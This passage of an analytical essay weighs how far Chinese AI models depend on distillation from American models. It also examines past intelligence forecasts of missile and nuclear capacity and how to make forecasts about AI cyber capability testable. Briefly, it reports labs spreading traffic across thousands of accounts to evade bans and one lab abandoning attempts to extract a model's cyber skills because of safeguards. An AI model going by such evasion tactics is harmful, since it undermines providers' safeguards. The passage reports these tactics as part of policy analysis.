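| Z.ai | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that nobody had published evidence for this (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

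In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), that Moonshot used "significant" Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. They also concluded from the "sheer scale" of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development, not a supplement to it. The House committees' November report likewise finds that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

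There is good evidence of extraction. Anthropic traced the February campaigns through network addresses and account data, in some cases to named researchers, and other companies had seen some of the same actors. The evidence about particular models is weaker. The advisory lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Most of them came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. DeepSeek kept updating both models, so the agencies may mean later versions, but most of the listed models came out too late to have helped train the original R1, whose release shook the stock market.

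Anthropic's report gives little support to the claim about Fable 5. According to the report, Moonshot sent requests mostly to Opus models, and only one of the distillation cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models. That case apparently concerned Z.ai, whose staff tried to extract Fable's cyber skills, gave up because of its safeguards and switched to models they considered less protected. The agencies may have other, unpublished evidence.

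### Why Ball and Lambert doubt the explanation

Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he did not think Kimi K3's performance "can be explained away by distillation", as Uren reports. OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025, so Ball had no obvious commercial reason to play it down.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has helped build open American models, gives a more technical argument in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. Developers use another model's answers mainly early in post-training, when the new model learns to predict them word by word, which gives it a start in an unfamiliar subject. Long rounds of reinforcement learning follow, in which the new model has to learn from its own attempts. Most of the computing at that stage goes into generating those attempts, and another model's outputs can't replace them. As developers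 devote more computing to reinforcement learning, the early stage accounts for less of the final result.

Lambert also thinks that Fable 5 came too late to have affected Kimi K3. Anthropic switched the model off from June 12 until July 1, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). That leaves little time to collect data, train on it and test the result. The timing doesn't rule out a small late addition, and the argument doesn't apply to older Claude models.

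Two further facts favour the sceptics. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot had to pre-train it on its own or rented chips. The model is also generally ahead of Opus 4.8 on Moonshot's own benchmarks, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, so copying Opus cannot fully explain its performance. When a model surpasses the one it was trained to copy, it is usually because its developer added something else.

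GLM-5.3 is a similar case. The advisory says Z.ai distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, yet GLM-5.3 scored well above GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench. If GPT-5.5 was the main teacher for hacking, practice must also have contributed a lot.

Distillation may still have been important. It could have brought Kimi K3 forward by several months even if it accounts for only a small part of what the model can do.

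### Stating the counterfactual

The question is how capable Kimi K3 would have been if Moonshot had not had those outputs. Write $Y_{D=1}$ for its score on some fixed test, and $Y_{D=0}$ for the score it would have had on the same date without them. The effect of distillation is

$$Y_{D=1} - Y_{D=0}$$

Nobody can observe the second term, and people who argue about it often mean different things by it. "Without them" could mean without Fable 5, without any closed American model, or without any teacher model at all. The advisory's list for Moonshot even includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose licence lets anyone train on its outputs. The answer also depends on whether the outputs are removed only from Kimi K3's training or from that of Moonshot's earlier models too, since an older Kimi trained on GPT-4o could have helped to train the new one.

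The answer depends mostly on what Moonshot would have done instead of distilling closed American models. It could have bought data, written its own or used an open-weight teacher. Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, started the post-training of its Inkling model with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Suppose Kimi K3 scores 60 on a test, but would have scored 56 with an open-weight teacher and 45 with no teacher. Distillation then adds 15 points, of which only four depend on access to closed American models.

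Most commentators expect a complete cut-off to have mild effects. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) predicts that it would not hamper Chinese laboratories "massively". Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies, which have plenty of their own data.

The closest available estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer reach a given capability with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. At the growth rates used earlier for chip losses, needing three times less compute would save a developer about five months, and needing six times less would save almost nine. Either would be large compared with a lag of three to seven months. But the estimate is based partly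 on student models much smaller than Kimi K3, and on comparisons with having no teacher model rather than with using the next-best one.

### Why counting accounts and tokens doesn't answer it

The number of accounts mostly shows how a developer spread its traffic to avoid bans. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period, or about 56 per account. Z.ai averaged at least 2,800 exchanges per account across 273 accounts.

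The number of exchanges is also a poor measure, because the exchanges served different purposes. Moonshot's 300,000 requests came from its own customers, who thought they were using Kimi, and Moonshot saved only some of the answers for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help with its research software, which could speed up a laboratory's work even if no model was trained on Claude's answers.

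Token counts come closer to measuring training data, but the benefit of additional tokens falls quickly, and some data even makes the student model worse. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens in the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February, enough to improve their post-training meaningfully. Epoch AI notes that about four billion are enough to distil R1. If most of the benefit comes from the first few billion, a developer that collects 100 billion gains far less than 25 times as much as one that collects four billion, and blocking 90% of its traffic may barely reduce that gain.

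The agencies' inference from the scale of use has the same flaw. Heavy use shows only that the outputs were worth what the developers paid, and developers using stolen credentials and shared subscriptions pay little for each answer. They therefore have reason to collect even data of little value.

### Data that could answer it

Moonshot could settle much of the question by training two copies of the same base model, one on Claude's outputs and one on the best data it could get elsewhere, then giving both the same reinforcement learning, but it has no reason to publish the result. Anthropic could run a similar experiment on an open-weight base model. Anthropic reports that distillation gave "significant uplift" in its own research, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese laboratories collected, but it has published no figures. The most useful figure would compare the uplift from distilling Claude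 with the uplift from distilling an open-weight model.

Outsiders could also compare laboratories' progress before and after their access changes. Suppose Chinese laboratories that relied on Claude gained ten points on some index in the six months before Anthropic blocked them and six points in the six months after, while other Chinese laboratories gained nine and then eight. The first group's gain fell by four points and the second's by one. If the two groups would otherwise have slowed equally, this suggests that losing Claude reduced the first group's gain by about three points.

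The comparison also assumes that the block worked. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. A comparison based on a partial block would understate the effect of a complete one.

### Have chip controls slowed Chinese developers?

People who evaluate chip controls have the same difficulty, since nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. They can look at changes over time instead. Epoch AI finds that the capability gap between American and Chinese models has not grown much, and tentatively guesses that this is because the compute gap has not grown much either. But this trend is hard to attribute to the controls, because smuggled and rented chips weakened them over the same period and reasoning models changed how much capability a given amount of compute could produce.

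Analysts could also compare Chinese laboratories with developers elsewhere that have little compute but face no such controls, such as France's Mistral, although these differ in funding, staff and customers too. The November rule mostly affects Chinese companies that rent their chips, so in 2027 analysts could compare them with Chinese companies that own data centres. But renters tend to be smaller and poorer, and some may have stocked up on computing time before the rule took effect.

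Distillation complicates all three comparisons. In its February post, Anthropic argued that people wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that chip controls have failed, when much of that progress depends on American models. Lambert thinks Chinese laboratories use those models partly because they are short of chips, since paying for a model's answers is a way of renting someone else's compute. If so, distillation is partly an effect of the controls, and an analyst should not simply subtract it. If the controls set a developer back eight months and the distillation they provoke recovers five, the net delay is three months. The delay would be the full eight months only if American companies could also stop the distillation, which Lambert considers almost impossible.

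## Have past assessments of a rival's capacity to build weapons been right?

Most forecasts of what Chinese AI developers could build are too recent to check. But intelligence agencies have estimated rivals' capacity to build missiles and nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and governments have published many of the original documents. The worst mistakes in those estimates often came from misjudging what a government had chosen to build, rather than what its engineers could build.

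### The missile gap

In February 1960, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental ballistic missiles on launchers by mid-1961. Their report, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, acknowledged that the critical part of the estimate was their judgment of how many missiles Soviet leaders wanted. They based that judgment partly on how many the Soviet Union would need for various military purposes. They had observed a steady series of test flights but had not yet positively identified any deployment site.

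The Air Force, which thought Soviet leaders wanted decisive superiority, forecast 640 missiles on launchers by mid-1963, while the other agencies expected 350 to 450. The agencies generally agreed that Soviet industry could build missiles as fast as the Air Force expected, at least until mid-1962, so their disagreement was mainly about intentions.

John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed "missile gap" in 1960. Estimates of Soviet missile strength were already diverging by then, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and they soon fell sharply.

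| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961 |
| --- | --- |
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| Later in 1960 | 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA), 200 (Air Force) |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (as of September) |

The new evidence came largely from the first American spy satellites, which had begun returning photographs in August 1960. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* concluded that the first Soviet ICBM worked but was too cumbersome to deploy widely. Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better one. The February 1960 forecast had therefore been roughly six to 20 times too high, even though Soviet industry could probably have built the missiles.

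The same February document forecast 250 launchers for medium-range missiles by mid-1961. The new evidence suggested 250 to 300, so this forecast was about right.

Satellite photographs also allowed a better method of forecasting. To estimate how many launchers there would be in mid-1963, analysts counted the launch complexes under construction, added those they expected to be started soon, and allowed for the time needed to finish them. Each complex had eight launchers. The high estimate assumed 25 existing launchers, eight complexes under construction and four more to come, for a total of 121 launchers. The low estimate assumed ten existing launchers, six complexes under construction and two more to come, for a total of 74. The analysts forecast 75 to 125. In October 1963, the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) put the number of operational launchers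 at 105 to 120.

The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* finds that later in the decade the agencies instead tended to underestimate Soviet forces, especially when forecasting several years ahead, because they did not realise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match the United States.

### Five years from a decision

In November 1995, US intelligence agencies estimated that within 15 years no country other than the major declared nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to threaten Canada or the 48 contiguous states. *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found this too certain. The agencies had admitted to gaps in their information, yet worded the main judgment as if its probability were 100%. They had also relied on assumptions without identifying them as such, including that no country would sell an ICBM and that developing one required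 about five years of flight tests.

Congress then created a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary. It reported in July 1998 that North Korea and Iran would each need only about five years, once they had decided to do so, to become able to cause "major destruction" in the United States, and that Iraq would need ten. Its report, *Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States*, adds that Washington might not know about such a decision for several of those years. The commission based these estimates on the spread of Soviet Scud missile technology, foreign help, and these countries' willingness to accept unreliable missiles.

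A month later, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket. It failed to put a satellite into orbit, but American analysts had not known about the third stage, and this supported the commission's warning about surprises.

The 1995 forecast nevertheless held for its full 15 years. North Korea's larger rocket failed in 2006 and 2009, and by November 2010 no new country had a missile that met the description. GAO's criticism was still fair, because one correct forecast doesn't show that the agencies were right to be certain. A forecast with only an 80% chance of being right would probably have come true too.

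The commission's accuracy is harder to judge. Greg Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official, called the commission "spectacularly wrong about its principal premise". By the fifth anniversary, none of these countries had tested a missile with even half the range of an ICBM (Thielmann 2003, *Rumsfeld Reprise?*). But the five years began when a country decided to build an ICBM, and nobody outside those governments knew when that was. North Korea first tested an ICBM in July 2017. That took five years, as estimated, if its leaders decided to build one in 2012, but almost four times as long if they decided in 1998.

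The commission also implied that the five years had already started, writing that both countries were pursuing the ability to threaten American territory "even now". Thielmann concludes that the commission was wrong about the countries' intentions, their speed or both.

According to Thielmann, the agencies began in their 1999 estimate to give more prominence to what "could" happen than to what was likely. They also dated a threat from the first flight test of a missile or satellite launcher, rather than from when a missile was ready for military use, as they had before. By this looser standard, North Korea's successful satellite launch in December 2012 could count as an ICBM threat, more than four years before the country tested an ICBM.

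By March 2026, North Korea had tested ICBMs that could reach the entire United States, according to the *Annual Threat Assessment* (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). Iran still had no ICBMs. In May 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had estimated that Iran could develop a militarily viable one by 2035 "should Tehran decide to pursue the capability". The DIA's estimate allowed up to ten years, compared with the five years from a decision that the commission had written of 27 years earlier.

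The DIA's graphic made the condition easy to miss. Relying on it, The Washington Times (2026) reported that Iran "will field 60 long-range missiles" by 2035. In his 2026 State of the Union address, President Trump said that Iran was working on missiles that would "soon" reach the United States. The Times of Israel's *Trump’s claim on Iranian missile development said unsupported by US intelligence* reports that sources familiar with the intelligence told Reuters his claim was exaggerated. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28.

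The commission's ten-year estimate for Iraq was never properly tested. It assumed that the United Nations would first lift its controls, but they were still in force when the United States invaded in 2003.

### Iraq and material from abroad

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) estimated that Iraq could build a nuclear weapon within "several months to a year" if it obtained enough fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium) from abroad, but otherwise probably not until 2007 to 2009.

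The later dates depended on Iraq having restarted its nuclear programme, which most of the agencies believed. Their evidence included Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, magnets and balancing machines, which they thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. They called this evidence "compelling", according to the Australian Parliament's *A Comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, saying that Iraq's activities did not make a compelling case for an integrated weapons programme.

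After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country. David Kay, who led the group until January 2004, found no evidence linking any activity directly to centrifuge development, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Iraqi scientists said the tubes were for rockets. The group's final report, published later that year, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear bomb than US intelligence agencies had known. The agencies had reason to fear missing another hidden programme, so in 2002 their analysts read ambiguous purchases as signs of one.

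The Washington Times (2004) reports that Kay still defended the estimate about material from abroad. The estimate was at least plausible, since Iraq had begun a crash programme after invading Kuwait in 1990, aiming to make a bomb in six to nine months from uranium it already had. But readers could learn almost nothing from it about the danger in 2002, because the agencies gave no probability that Iraq would obtain the material.

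The agencies had "high confidence" in this conditional estimate. They had only "moderate confidence" that Iraq did not yet have a weapon or enough material for one, according to CBS News. A hurried reader could easily have concluded with high confidence that Iraq was months from a bomb.

### Breakout time

Analysts have had much better data on Iran's breakout time, which is how long it would need to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. Like the Rumsfeld Commission's five years, breakout time is counted from a decision to proceed, but analysts can calculate it from the number of centrifuges and the stock of enriched uranium.

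Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that weapons need, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share step by step. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). If a plant turns $F$ kilograms of feed into $P$ kilograms of product and $W$ kilograms of waste, the work is

$$\text{SWU} = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

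where $x_P$, $x_W$ and $x_F$ are the shares of uranium-235 in each. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses 25 kg of uranium-235 as its rough measure of enough for a bomb, which is about 28 kg of uranium at 90%. Starting from natural uranium and leaving 0.3% in the waste, this takes about 5,400 SWU. Starting from uranium already enriched to 60%, and leaving 20% in the waste, it takes only about 62.

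Breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. A plant with 5,000 centrifuges, each doing 0.9 separative work units a year, would need about 14 months starting from natural uranium, but only five days starting from uranium already enriched to 60%. To keep Iran's breakout time at about a year, the 2015 nuclear deal therefore limited both its centrifuges, to about 5,000 working machines of an early type at its main enrichment plant, and its stock of low-enriched uranium. The calculation leaves out the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges and to build a working weapon.

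Inspectors could count Iran's centrifuges and weigh its uranium. They could also notice if Iran began to divert material, so outsiders had a good chance of learning when the estimated time to a bomb had begun to run. With the Rumsfeld Commission's estimate, outsiders had no way to know when the estimated period had begun. Inspectors could not predict whether Iran would decide to build a bomb.

Much of this ended in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. The IAEA last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or roughly ten times the amount needed for one bomb. IAEA guidelines call for checking such material every month, but inspectors have been unable to verify it since the bombing, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran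 had declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the attack. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

The formula still works, but without inspections nobody outside Iran knows what numbers to put into it. If Iran has access to the 60% uranium and a hidden plant with 500 centrifuges of the type in the example, its breakout time is about seven weeks. If it has no working centrifuges, it must first build some. Nobody can now check whether the breakout times calculated before the bombing were right either, because Iran is not known to have attempted a breakout while those plants were running.

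### Are chips like centrifuges?

Advanced chips, like centrifuges, are physical machines whose output depends on their number, speed and running time, and a large project needs thousands of them. Few companies can make the best chips. Large data centres, like missile sites, are visible from space during construction.

Outsiders cannot count AI chips nearly as well, though. The IAEA reported Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% to a tenth of a kilogram, while Epoch AI's high estimate for chips smuggled into China is more than five times its low estimate. No inspectors count chips in Chinese data centres, and a chip used to train models one month may be used to serve customers the next.

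Better chip counts would help, but they would not make estimates of AI breakout time as reliable as those for Iran once were. The work needed to enrich uranium from 60% to 90% stays the same, while the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls at an uncertain rate as methods improve. If 10,000 chips can train such a model in 90 days now, in two years they might need about 22 days or two and a half, depending on whether methods become two or six times as efficient every year. Developers can learn many of these methods from published papers or by hiring a competitor's staff.

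Models can also be stolen or given away. A thief who copies a model's weights gets a working model without training one, and the owner keeps the original. Enriched uranium can be stolen too, but the thief needs more of it for the next bomb.

Breakout time also relies on a common, if approximate, threshold of 25 kg of uranium-235. AI has no comparable threshold for compute, and a model may become dangerous in hacking long before it can help anyone make a biological weapon. An AI version of breakout time would need a separate threshold for each capability, such as completing a particular simulated attack in half of all attempts.

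### Ordinary forecasts are more accurate

The best-known mistakes are a small and unusual sample of intelligence work. For a much larger sample, Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, collected 3,881 judgments, almost all of those in the reports that 15 Canadian government analysts wrote on the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. About 60% were unconditional forecasts. The analysts had given most of these a numerical probability in internal versions of their reports, and two outside experts determined what had happened. This left 1,514 forecasts after Mandel and Barnes excluded those without numbers or with unclear outcomes, and a few others.

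In 94% of these cases, the analysts gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that did not. Their average Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), was 0.074, where 0 is perfect. Giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.24. The analysts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 13 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too cautious. Events they called 75% likely, for instance, tended to happen more than 75% of the time.

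The exclusions do not explain the good result. Counting the forecasts with unclear outcomes raised the score only to 0.090, and treating vague words such as "could" as 50% raised it to 0.097. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up with 2,013 forecasts expressed in words, again found the analysts well calibrated and somewhat underconfident.

We can learn little from these results about forecasts like the Rumsfeld Commission's. Mandel and Barnes left out all conditional forecasts, about 580 judgments or 15% of the total. The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, point out that 96% of the remaining forecasts covered less than a year. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts did worst on long-term forecasts, often of five years or more. Tetlock and Mellers also suspect that many of the Canadian questions were easy, since over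 half the forecasts were made with near certainty and proved correct. The Brier score also penalizes false alarms and missed events equally, although missing a war is usually much worse than wrongly predicting one.

### The danger of choosing famous failures

Historians write about the missile gap and Iraq because the estimates were wrong and the consequences were large. Few people have heard of the accurate 1960 forecast for medium-range missiles. Suppose agencies made 500 estimates of foreign weapons programmes and got 50 badly wrong. A book about the ten most notorious would contain only failures, even though only 10% of the estimates were badly wrong. Nobody has published the complete list needed to calculate the real error rate, and secrecy probably hides some successes and some failures.

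The agencies that exaggerated in the two famous cases also underestimated Soviet missile forces later in the 1960s and Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, so those two cases don't justify cutting every estimate of a Chinese developer's capacity. Tetlock and Mellers warn that agencies often respond to a public failure by trying only to avoid repeating it. An agency blamed for a false alarm then becomes slower to raise any alarm and more likely to miss a real threat.

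## How can claims about future capacity be made falsifiable?

The Canadian forecasts could be scored because most of them had a probability and a clear outcome. Warnings about Chinese AI developers often have neither. An invented but typical example is "Chinese laboratories could soon release something as dangerous as Claude Mythos Preview." No event could prove this wrong, because "could" is compatible with nothing happening, "soon" sets no deadline, and people can dispute what "as dangerous as" means.

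### The parts of a testable claim

Suppose an analyst had wanted to make that warning testable in April 2026, just after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

| Part | Vague version | Testable version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | "As dangerous as Mythos Preview" | An open-weight model builds at least 80% as many complete exploits as Mythos Preview on the same tasks |
| Date | "Soon" | Developer publishes the weights by October 7, 2026 |
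| Probability | "Could" | 70% |
| Elicitation standard | None | Ten attempts per task, no safeguards, and software that has already reproduced one of the developer's own scores |
| Resolution criterion | None | Results count if they appear within 90 days of the deadline; if nobody runs the test, the forecast is void |
| Judge | None | UK AISI |

The elicitation standard matters because GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 or 8.34 points out of 16 in Japan, depending on three software settings. The 90 days allow for test results, which usually come out after the model does. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, and Anthropic published its comparison with Mythos Preview on September 29, eight days before the deadline in the table.

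A forecaster may have to make a claim before the best test for it exists. Anthropic wrote in May that no public exploit benchmark had been hard enough for Mythos Preview when the model came out, and that ExploitBench had appeared since, so an analyst in April could not have named that test. In such cases, the forecaster can name a judge and a general method, and let the judge choose the tasks.

Even the name "Mythos Preview" is ambiguous. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that testers used both an early version, which was about as good at cyber tasks as GPT-5.5, and the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to selected defenders in April. A rival could match the early version and still be far behind the later one.

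Capacity is harder to test than release, because a developer may build a model without releasing it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that Moonshot will build a certain model by the deadline, and a 70% chance that it will publish the weights if it does. Outsiders can check only the combined forecast, a 56% chance that Moonshot will do both. If it doesn't publish the weights, the 80% estimate may still have been right, because Moonshot may have built the model and not released it.

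Some forecasters already write questions with precise criteria. FutureSearch (2026) considers whether an open-weight model will rank first on a major overall leaderboard for at least 25% of the days in 2027. The 25% threshold prevents a brief lead from settling the question.

### Why intelligence analysts put numbers on words

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who soon afterwards took charge of the CIA's national estimates, told a State Department official that he took this to mean odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. The official was startled because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

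Kent told this story in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. He proposed giving each phrase a range of odds, because people can agree on a phrase while disagreeing about the danger, and neither they nor their readers will notice. Some colleagues objected that numbers would make guesses look scientific.

US intelligence agencies now follow a similar scheme, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203):

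| Phrase | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

ICD 203 treats confidence separately from likelihood, as a judgment about the evidence and reasoning behind an estimate. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The same analyst might think it likely that Moonshot will have a certain model by next summer, but with low confidence, because the estimate depends on a guess about its chips. Under the directive, analysts should not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, since readers easily mistake "high confidence" for "very likely".

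The phrases are still too broad for some decisions. In the earlier hospital example, a $1 million backup programme would halve the expected loss from a $50 million attack, so it is worth buying if the chance of an attack is above 4%. "Almost no chance" includes probabilities both above and below 4%. The directive binds only intelligence agencies, so congressional committees, CAISI and company executives can use "likely" however they want.

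### Scoring two forecasters

Suppose that in April 2026 two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, estimated the chance that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview at building exploits within six months. Ana said 0.7 and Ben said 0.2. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, would be:

| | Ana (0.7) | Ben (0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model matches | $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ | $(0.2-1)^2 = 0.64$ |
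| No model matches | $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ | $(0.2-0)^2 = 0.04$ |

The score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is $b$ but announces $q$, the score to expect is

$$b(1-b) + (q-b)^2$$

which is lowest when $q = b$. If Ben really believes 0.2, he expects a score of 0.16 by saying so. Announcing 0.7 to get people's attention would raise this to 0.41.

One result is weak evidence of who is the better forecaster. If the true chance was 20%, Ana would still beat Ben one time in five. Ben's figure also had a reasonable basis. Epoch AI later estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind that trend, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview, but GLM-5.3 arrived in less than five.

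### Did GLM-5.3 match Mythos Preview?

Ana and Ben can't be scored until someone defines "match". Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (13.7%).

GLM-5.3 fell short by 1.5 percentage points, so Ben wins if "match" means at least as many successes, and Ana wins if it means no statistically significant difference. If all 820 attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from 3 points in GLM-5.3's favour to 6 points in Mythos Preview's, and two equally good models would differ by 1.5 points or more in over half of such comparisons.

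If matching requires at least as many successes, chance can determine the result when two models are nearly equal. If it requires only that the difference not be significant, matching is easier on a small test. For example, with one attempt at each of 41 tasks, a model with two successes would count as matching a model with six, because the difference would not be significant.

The attempts weren't independent either. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, so 410 attempts works out at ten per task. GLM-5.3's 50 successes could have come from exploiting five flaws every time and the rest never, in which case the later attempts on each flaw added almost no information. A common correction reduces $n$ attempts, with $m$ on each task, to an effective number of

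$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between attempts on the same task. If $\rho$ is 0.5, 410 attempts are worth about 75. The 95% interval for GLM-5.3's success rate on flaws of this kind would then be roughly 5% to 20%, instead of 9% to 15%.

Both models attempted the same flaws, so an analyst should compare their results flaw by flaw. A single flaw could account for the whole gap of six successes if Mythos Preview exploited it in six of its ten attempts and GLM-5.3 never did.

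Other reasonable rules also disagree:

| Meaning of "match" | Result |
| --- | --- |
| At least as many complete exploits | No, 50 against 56 |
| No statistically significant difference | Yes |
| At least 80% as many complete exploits | Yes, 89% |
| 95% confidence interval entirely above 80% | No, it starts at about 63% even if attempts are independent |
| Higher average ExploitBench score, using CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 | Yes, about 61% against 57.2% |
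| Higher average ExploitBench score, using Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3 | No, 54.4% against 57.2% |
| At least as good on Anthropic's second test, of 100 tasks | No, 4% against 6% |

The rule in the first table, at least 80% as many exploits, seems a good compromise. It allows for a small shortfall that would hardly matter to a defender and, unlike the significance rule, doesn't reward a small test. Ana scores 0.09 under this rule and Ben scores 0.64. But the rule would be far less convincing if someone had chosen it after seeing the results.

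A matching score on ExploitBench also covers only one part of hacking. According to KrASIA, Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-5.3 was better at finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation or complete operations.

### What people actually forecast that spring

Few of the public statements from spring 2026 had both a number and a date. In April, Goldstein wrote in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* that leading AI companies copy one another's capabilities "typically within months", and that Mythos Preview would almost certainly be no exception. GLM-5.3 fits this prediction, but a model that arrived after two months or after 20 would have fit it too.

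AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio estimated in April that leading Chinese models were roughly six months behind in raw capability, according to Fortune (2026). His estimate described the present, and it becomes a forecast only if we assume that the lag stays the same and applies to cyber skills. On those assumptions, a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview was due around October 7. GLM-5.3's weights came out about six weeks before that, which is close for a rough estimate.

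Lambert gave a wider range in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, also in April, calling it "a total blessing" that open models reproduce a closed laboratory's capabilities only after six to 18 months. GLM-5.3 arrived less than six months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. However, Lambert was counting from when the capability existed inside the laboratory, and Anthropic had an early version before April, so the lag is longer by his measure. He also guessed that a model like Mythos might have 8 trillion parameters and need about 100 H100 chips to run, at around $10,000 a day. GLM-5.3 has less than a tenth as many parameters, which means many more people can afford to run it than his guess implied.

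On May 5, Amodei estimated that Chinese models were six to 12 months behind (Fortune (2026)). American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'* reports that he treated this lag as the time left to repair the flaws Mythos had found. If the lag is counted from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, his range ran from October 2026 to April 2027, and GLM-5.3 was more than a month early. On Epoch AI's broader measure, GLM-5.3 fell inside his range. Amodei gave no probability, so his estimate can't have a Brier score under either reading.

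An anonymous website, *Citizen Hacker*, was much more exact. It defined parity with Mythos by scores on three benchmarks, including 83.1% on CyberGym, and counted down to the day an unrestricted model would reach all three. In August, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym (Axios), passing the cyber threshold after about four months. But CyberGym tests whether a model can crash a program when given a description of the flaw, which is much easier than building a complete exploit, so passing the threshold doesn't show that a model matches Mythos at building exploits. Epoch AI also suspects that the best models have essentially reached the highest score the benchmark allows.

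The clearest probability comes from Manifold, a play-money betting site. Its question *Stephen Casper*, named after an AI safety researcher, was whether a system with cyber capabilities comparable to Mythos would be widely available by December 31, 2026. In mid-June, the market's probability was 90%. If GLM-5.3 settles the question as "yes", as it probably should, that forecast's Brier score is 0.01.

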